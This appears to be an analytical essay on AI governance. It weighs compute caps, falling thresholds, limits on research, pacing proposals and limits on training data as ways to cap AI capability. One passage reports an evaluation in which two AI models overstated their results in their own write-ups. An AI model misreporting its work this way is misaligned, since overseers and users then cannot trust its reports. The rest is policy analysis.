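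| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report incidents |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incidents |
| Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Regulation would cover more models from large developers |
| Aguirre's hard cap | A fixed maximum | Prohibition |
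| The treaty regime Barnett analyses | A fixed maximum | Prohibition |

Better algorithms can let developers train a dangerous model with less compute than a fixed threshold. If the threshold only triggers reporting, the authorities lose information about the model, but if it is a cap on compute, it no longer prohibits the model.

People who want to revise the reporting thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 as training budgets grow rapidly. Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold to 10^25 because capable models now need less compute. Both proposals are reasonable, since a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as budgets grow, while also missing more and more capable models as they need less compute.

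The prohibitions exist only as proposals. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast an AI system may perform inference. Aguirre concedes that this "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems" but thinks it would probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He chooses to limit compute, he explains in Chapter 8, because software crosses borders at almost no cost, whereas the necessary chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Chips can also carry security features. A governor could license a set amount of training or inference and withhold the next licence, or limit which other chips a chip may connect to.

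Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest version of this case. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable (a government can keep people from getting chips) and quantifiable, and they relied, as Miotti does, on the narrow supply chain for chips. They also listed algorithmic progress as a feasibility problem, which one of their safeguards makes worse. They advised governments not to regulate small-scale compute, in order to protect privacy and ordinary computing, but as algorithms improve, dangerous training runs will need less compute and move towards the exempt scale.

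Hardware enforcement would also take years. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. A cap with a thousandfold margin when governments agreed to it could therefore have no margin left by the time chips could enforce it. Until then, regulators would rely largely on figures reported by developers, and Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

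### The Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier. He said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong.

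The 10^26 threshold that US officials chose in 2023 is the best real example of the erosion argument. No deployed model had reached it at the time. If they had made it a hard cap on each training run, most of this year's Claude models would have been legal, including some that can do things no 2023 model could. Kaplan expects the trend to continue. According to 机器之心, he thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer with no limits on its internal pace could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26.

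In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to that summer's OpenAI hack. McCandlish attributes the gap to the law's reliance on a compute threshold. He wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He says the lower threshold that Anthropic proposes would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, though the disclosure also flatters the company.

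Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that methods which became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of three. If both guesses are right, a model as good as Fable 5 would now need about 10^26, so a capability that was above the limit when Anthropic trained Fable 5 is now roughly at it.

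Nesov also suspects that one of the smaller Claude models was trained partly on the output of a larger one, which would not exist under a hard cap. The disclosure therefore can't prove that Anthropic would have reached the same capabilities if every run had stayed below 10^26. It does show that the finished models are below that threshold, so the threshold fails as a test of whether a model is at the frontier.

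### Replacing training compute with inference compute

A developer under a training cap need not wait for better algorithms. It can spend more compute each time the model runs.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training compute trades off against inference compute in the board game Hex. He trained many game-playing networks and varied how long each one searched ahead before moving. With ten times the training compute, a player could play equally well on about a fifteenth of the inference compute, so a developer with only a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference by using about fifteen times as much compute on each move.

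In language models, extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only on some problems. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra inference compute on mathematics problems. On problems it already solved some of the time, it outperformed a model about 14 times its size for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, more pretraining helped more than extra inference. Extra inference seems better at making occasional successes reliable than at creating new abilities, so a training cap still partly limits abilities that no capped model has.

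The exchange requires little extra hardware for anyone who needs only a few answers. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), whereas a handful can run it. If a model runs on eight GPUs, a fifteenfold increase brings the total to 120, still a tiny fraction of the training cluster. A fifteenfold rise in running costs would be ruinous for a company with millions of customers, but someone who wants a single working cyberattack would pay it only once. Barnett thinks that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If smaller clusters were enough, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training.

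Aguirre's limit on inference speed is meant to deal with this. It would work well against dangers that depend on speed, such as a system that reacts to every human countermeasure within seconds. But a limit on operations per second does not limit the total number of operations. A system that needs fifteen times as much inference to solve a problem can run for fifteen times as long, and the delay may not matter when the task is designing a weapon or proving a theorem.

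In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, concluded that compute thresholds as then designed were likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones, and techniques applied after training or during inference improve performance while adding little or nothing to the count of training operations.

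Her examples mostly compare models from different years, so they are good evidence that a fixed compute limit becomes outdated. They are weaker evidence that compute was a poor guide when regulators chose it, since at any one time more compute with the same method predictably lowers the loss. Her point about prediction is a stronger objection to a hard cap than to a reporting threshold. A regulator can adjust a reporting threshold after a surprise, but whoever sets a permanent cap has to know in advance which abilities lie on either side of it, for methods that don't exist yet.

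### Gains that depend on scale

The best reply to the erosion argument is that a cap may slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as compute budgets grow, and so does the advantage of Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between network size and training text over the rule it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Chinchilla's rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. At the small scales where researchers had worked out the older rule, the two perform about equally well. As budgets grew, efficiency measured against the LSTM would appear to rise every year even if nobody invented anything. A cap would stop that part of the measured progress.

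Algorithmic progress would erode a compute cap more slowly than measured gains suggest if those gains partly reflect growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how he thinks companies calculate the gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2025 model used 10^25 FLOP and the 2026 model used 3 × 10^25, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If compute is fixed, a fairer test would be to train the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP and calculate how much the 2025 methods would need to match that result. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the gain is 2.5-fold, and a cap with a tenfold margin would last 2.5 years instead of 1.9. But Davidson soundly argues that if companies compare methods every few months, compute grows little between comparisons,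 so scale can't inflate the measured gain much. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the matter.

The size of the effect also depends on how high the cap is. The rate of 1.5-fold a year that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' results applies to compute budgets far below today's frontier. A developer held at 10^26 FLOP would still have nearly all the methods that made this year's Claude models efficient, and would lose only those that improve efficiency only in larger runs. So the reply supports a very low cap but gives little support to one at 10^26.

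A low cap would also change what researchers work on. The leading laboratories now have little reason to look for methods that help only small runs, but if the law confined all of them to small runs, they would put their best people on that problem. The speedrun suggests that small-scale progress can be fast. Its original run used only about 7 × 10^18 operations, and volunteers cut the time fifteenfold in a year.

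Progress might even accelerate with compute held constant, if AI systems do more of the research. Tadepalli models an AI industry with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, progress keeps speeding up only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run the automated researchers falls quickly enough. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

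The model behind that result leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the result is not a forecast for a world with a cap. The model fixes the amount of hardware that runs automated researchers, but a cap on the size of training runs would let that hardware grow. Aguirre's limit on inference therefore looks more useful against a runaway than the limit on training, because it restricts how fast automated researchers can work. If g rises over time, all the waits in the erosion table are too long.

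### Holding back the frontier

A compute cap that becomes less effective as algorithms improve can still make the most capable systems weaker than they would otherwise be. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone who already trains models gets a better one for the same money. The developers with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, so society has some time to prepare before it spreads.

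A cap stops compute budgets from growing and adding to the performance effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one. After three years, it would be 3,375 times the starting level without a cap and 27 times with one, a 125-fold difference. Anyone who wants time for safety research, or for governments to organise, has good reason to value this slower growth, even though effective compute keeps rising under the cap.

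The cap would not, however, stop more developers from reaching it. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would cost about one fifty-eighth as much after ten years. Because the leading laboratories could not respond by building larger models, smaller companies and poorer states would catch up with them, and the lead time that Pilz and colleagues describe would shrink. The most capable models would be weaker than without a cap, but regulators would have many more developers to oversee.

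Eventually the hardware that people need for a dangerous model becomes too common to watch. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer GPU is enough, and compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible. A GPU that sustained 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The compute needed for a model that takes 10^26 operations today would have to fall about 32,000-fold before that GPU could supply it in a year. At threefold a year that takes a little over nine years, and at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold it takes about 26. Better chips would shorten both times, as would several people pooling their GPUs.

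## Whether a falling limit or limits on research can keep the ceiling in place

If better algorithms raise capability under a fixed compute cap, governments could lower the cap to hold capability fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a March 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient.

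Later proposals give more detail on who would lower the limit. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international institution train the most advanced models. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute threshold that would start at about 10^24 FLOP and fall over time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would leave revisions to an expert panel that meets regularly. They note that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's compute threshold without full parliamentary approval, so there is a precedent for changing a threshold quickly.

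### How far the cap has to fall

To hold capability constant, a compute cap that starts at K₀ must fall to K₀/g^t after t years, where g is still the factor by which required compute falls each year. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and uses three values of g from the published range.

| Years after the law | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
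| 3 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 10^16 |

After five years the right cap could be anywhere between about 10^25 and 10^21, and an error in the yearly rate compounds. Suppose regulators lower the cap threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold. Effective compute at the legal maximum then grows 3.3-fold a year, and after five years it is about 410 times the intended limit. If regulators instead lower the cap tenfold a year while the compute needed falls threefold, effective compute at the legal maximum shrinks to about 1/410 of the intended limit, and developers lose the right to train models that everyone had agreed were safe.

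As the cap falls, smaller and smaller machines can also break it. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. The next table gives the time until the cap is low enough for a machine to break it by running for a year.

| Machine | Operations in a year | Under the rule at 3-fold | Under the rule at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 years | 2.6 years |
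| One H100 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 7.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Consumer GPU sustaining 10^14 a second | 3.2 × 10^21 | 9.4 years | 4.5 years |

Real training runs get perhaps half of a chip's full speed, which adds only about eight months to the H100 figures if algorithms improve threefold a year. So a cap that keeps pace with algorithms would restrict a university server within about three to six years and a gaming computer within about five to nine. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the cap would be so low by the tenth year that the consumer GPU could exceed it in under two minutes. That is probably too little computation to train a dangerous model, so progress at that rate would presumably stop first. But nobody knows at what amount of computation it would stop, and a regulator who guessed too high would stop lowering the cap too soon, allowing AI to rise above the intended ceiling.

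Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the panel use a suite of broad capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record, the panel can lower the cap. This is sensible because the panel measures the saving at a harmless level, so nobody has to train a dangerous model. But it assumes that a method saves as much compute at the dangerous level as at the harmless one. The evidence that some methods help more at larger scale suggests that the panel would often underestimate the saving. Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial safety margin, though their reason is that capability tests are still imprecise.

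The panel would also learn of each new method only after somebody had used it. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If researchers found something similar just after an annual revision, developers could spend most of a year training under a cap seven times too high. Lowering the cap afterwards would not remove the models they had already trained.

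### Whether a compute cap slows the search for better algorithms

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap might reduce g as well as limit the models. The cap would then not have to fall as fast. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated from the original papers how many total operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers used.

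Many important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips with a combined speed of less than a tenth of one H100. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about eleven hours. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing one of the Transformer's main steps, took about 6 × 10^20 operations. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but testing it required the equivalent of 50 H100s.

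Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on either the total operations each researcher could use in a given period or the hardware each could own. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than an ordinary limit on single training runs. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

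The count treats all 36 innovations as equal. A strict cap would have allowed the Transformer, probably the most valuable of them, so the half it allowed may account for well over half of the total gain. But the papers leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that an idea still held at scale, so discovery took more compute than Barnett's figures show. He also covers only pretraining methods that open models use.

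Experiments are also using more compute. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would use around 10^24 operations, and a cap at that level might slow research. But researchers may be using more compute mainly because they have more, and Barnett suspects this is part of the reason. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

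Whitfill and Wu used data on spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. When they measured compute as the total available for research, they found an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let extra researchers make up for missing chips. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. Data on four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which estimate is right.

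Even the second result supports a falling cap less than it seems to. If the largest legal training run shrinks to a third of its size each year, a laboratory that keeps its hardware can run three times as many full-size experiments as the year before.

AI models do a growing share of research labour, but they are still weak at inventing new methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. The test covered only one method and its result will soon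 be out of date, but it suggests that, for now, a law restricting what human researchers do would still slow the discovery of new methods.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI proposes restricting the research directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Barnett helped draft it, and his findings help explain why it does not rely on a compute cap alone. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles.

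| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Controlled or prohibited |

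Some freely available models already exceed the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train equally capable ones again with today's methods. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and a threshold set too high could be catastrophic. Without the separate limit on further training, developers could keep improving the large models they had trained before the cap fell.

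A technical body would update the thresholds based on secure tests of new models. Its director could make emergency changes for up to thirty days, after which the treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve them. This emergency power is a good way to respond to a sudden breakthrough, but only if inspectors know about it.

Scher and colleagues describe what happens if lower thresholds alone must offset better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks to a third each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it falls to a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so home computers would come under the rule after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. That is sooner than under a cap that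 starts at 10^26, because the treaty's limit starts much lower.

The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they restrict research to make such monitoring unnecessary. They also want to prevent sudden advances like the Transformer, and to stop researchers from developing alternatives to deep learning that might need far less compute.

The restricted research areas include AI training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. They also include training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". Research on applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only permitted methods.

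The word "dramatically" leaves an important gap, because most refinements are small. If ten methods each make training 12% more efficient and their gains multiply, training becomes about three times as efficient, though none of them is dramatic on its own. An authority that wanted to keep g close to 1 would have to restrict these small refinements too, and many ordinary machine-learning researchers work on them. The other half of the definition covers research that moves capability "toward superintelligent performance", a level the treaty defines only loosely.

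### What counts as capabilities research

Researchers who want to slow AI development faced the same problem in November 2026. They want to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI, so an auditor has to know which work counts. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the listed activities should substantially slow progress, companies should not be able to escape the limit by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

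Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all three criteria most easily. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep their access to models. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect test, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. If auditors found the rules too hard to apply, the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development could be dropped.

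Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take a similarly broad view, counting any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute for experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and using models inside the company for any of these. They too say that a precise definition is hard to give. For instance, a safety team that learns why a model fails at long tasks may also have learned how to make it succeed.

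In their example, an unrestricted company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and a paced one uses 19%, with most of the difference going to customers. In a blog version of the proposal, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They see that year as time to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

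The definition looks good enough for that purpose, since an auditor can overlook some research and still slow a laboratory a great deal. A permanent ceiling needs a much stricter one. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to slow companies whose progress depends on huge numbers of experiments. But the Transformer experiments used only about as much compute as one chip now provides in half a day. A rule that ignored such work could delay progress by a year and still let through a discovery that made the cap several times too high.

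### Amodei's speed limit

Unlike a falling cap, Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit does not restrict how capable AI eventually becomes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing improvements in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that includes a speed limit.

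The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. A developer that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Unlike a falling cap, this rule would not require regulators to know how much compute a dangerous model needs or how fast algorithms are improving. They would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, but they could compare each new model with its predecessor instead of an absolute level.

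Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that if every incremental improvement had to wait, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

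Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that system by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, much more than Lifland's estimate. Lifland's lower figures are more believable, because Häggström deliberately assumes that no progress happens during a wait, whereas a laboratory could keep working with its older models. Häggström thinks such a short delay is inadequate, and compares the proposal to driving slightly slower through fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver should stop.

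That objection is fair if any AI above some level would be uncontrollable no matter when it was built. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. If he is right, a few extra months spent on safety could matter. His proposal could also become stricter if an agency kept extending the wait. That would in effect put a ceiling on the models that companies may use for AI research, though not on those they may train or sell.

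Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people support pacing without knowing how it would work. People also mean different things by the term. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. Under that definition, a slowdown, like a fixed ceiling, requires somebody to specify a level.

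### Cost, secrecy and freedom of research

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with the stakes of regulating too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable.

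Her first reply is strong if continuing AI development carries anything like the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues use in their argument. It is much weaker if, as Amodei believes, the right choices can make the risks very small. Leicht worries instead that AI development might resume from a worse position after a halt. If chips kept improving in the meantime, for example, the first training runs afterwards could be a huge jump. The treaty deals with this by restricting research on better AI chips, which makes it more coherent but also requires giving up more.

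If an undeclared project found a much better algorithm, the official cap would be too high, and inspectors would not know to lower it. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to monitor through interviews and intelligence agencies. This could plausibly work while discovery depends on people, but it would fail once AI systems could do the research on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research.

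The treaty would also require a lot of secrecy. Details of its tests would normally stay secret, and one of its precedents is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is classified from the moment someone produces it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public while delaying superintelligence until 2040. Regulators would then know how efficient the best methods were and could set a falling cap more accurately, but anyone planning to break the rules would have those methods too. Safety researchers face the same choice. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted researchers to build safer systems by getting the same capability out of smaller opaque models, but warned that applying these techniques to the largest models could make those far more capable.

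Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That comparison is weaker than they suggest. Governments can tolerate some leaks of nuclear research because anyone building a bomb still needs scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who learns a sufficiently efficient training method might need only a few ordinary chips.

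That difference is also the best argument for restricting the research. If the methods spread, governments could keep the ceiling only by inspecting the computers of millions of people. The treaty would instead restrict the work of perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Anyone who finds both unacceptable has to give up on using limits on compute to keep the ceiling in place.

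## Whether limiting data holds capability down

If a government finds it too hard to cap compute and police research, it could restrict the data that models learn from. It could limit how much text a developer uses, bar the best sources, or make developers remove certain subjects, such as virology or hacking. Limiting the amount of text is more effective than one might expect, because extra compute makes up for only part of the shortage. But developers with enough compute can also generate their own data. Removing a subject is much better at keeping a model from learning facts than at keeping it from learning skills.

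### Unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by modern standards, and no limit on computation. They first tried the obvious approach of training a bigger network and showing it the same text several times. Past a certain point, both steps made the network memorise its training text and get worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

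Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with this stronger penalty the loss fell steadily as the network grew. They then trained several networks separately and averaged the predictions, which eventually helped more than enlarging a single network.

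| Method | Lowest loss | Perplexity | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 42.5 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 | 30.9 | 458 million tokens |
| The same, averaging unlimited networks | 3.17 | 23.8 | 1.03 billion tokens |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best system the team actually trained averaged five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each. It did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

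The gains from enlarging a single network level off quickly. The fitted loss is 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to 14 billion lowers the loss by about 0.03, and all further growth lowers it by less than 0.004 in total. Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited text would bring the loss down to about 1.9. Infinite compute on 200 million tokens would achieve a little under a third of the reduction from 3.75 to that level.

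By this measure a limit on text holds better than a limit on compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they make up for a fivefold shortage of compute in about a year and a half. Here, unlimited compute makes up for a fivefold shortage of text and no more. But 3.17 is the floor for one method, and Kim and colleagues got there from 3.75 with fairly simple changes, in a field that had mostly assumed text was unlimited. People show how much further data efficiency might go. By a common estimate, a thirteen-year-old has heard or read up to 100 million words, fewer than the roughly 160 million in this training text, and talks far better than any of these networks. (Children also see and touch things, so the comparison is rough.)

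The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same fivefold gain. If the gain also held at 10 trillion tokens, developers legally limited to that amount could do what now takes about 50 trillion, though this extrapolates more than 6,000-fold beyond the largest test. The gain can be bigger when a model has already had general training. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. Averaging the outputs of eight such models gave a score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the whole collection in the usual way.

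A limit on data would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute. At about four bytes a token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A large data centre shows up in satellite images, but nobody can tell from outside how much text a developer has copied.

### The forecasts that text would run out

Some researchers expected a shortage of text to limit AI even without any law limiting data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) compared the supply of public text written by people with the growth of training sets. It estimated the effective supply at around 300 trillion tokens, after discounting poor text and allowing for some repetition. The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, so the median forecast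 was that developers would be using the whole supply by 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Even if the forecast was right, the data shortage would come too late to hold capability near today's level. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training a model on the full supply of data, with a network sized to match, would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 500 times the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws.

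Others thought the limit had already arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human training data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world had reached "peak data". The first year of the forecast range is now almost over, and models are still improving quickly, partly because developers get more of the improvement from later stages of training, which need little new human text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's October 2026 model as its earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training, including RL across hundreds of subject areas, and reports gains in all of them.

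### Making up for missing or inferior text

Barring developers from the best sources, such as books and journals, would probably reduce capability less than one might expect. Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which carefully filtered web pages trained better models than hand-picked collections did. In another study they cite, the best results came from discarding half of an already cleaned web collection. Patel and Han found that newer text collections improved efficiency more than newer training methods did, and selection is a large part of the reason. Selection also weakens a cap on the quantity of data, because a developer who has to use less text will drop the worst text first.

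Developers can also train models on text that models generate. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of eight networks with 300 million parameters each, used the group to generate text, and trained a single network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The student kept 83% of the group's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run. Even a single network could teach a new network of its own size to outperform it. The teacher was trained on the same 200 million tokens, so the student gained no new information about the world. It learned more from the same data, perhaps because it combined what the teacher had learned with what it learned itself. Mixing in the original text was important, because several earlier studies found that models trained on generated text became worse.

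Distillation from a much stronger model is quicker still. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Microsoft AI (2026) accepts that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities, but trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model without distillation because the resulting model is harder to steer. This kind of distillation can't by itself break a worldwide ceiling, since the stronger model has to exist first. It does undermine a limit on each developer's data, because a student model trained on a small, legal amount of human text can acquire much of what its teacher learned from far more.

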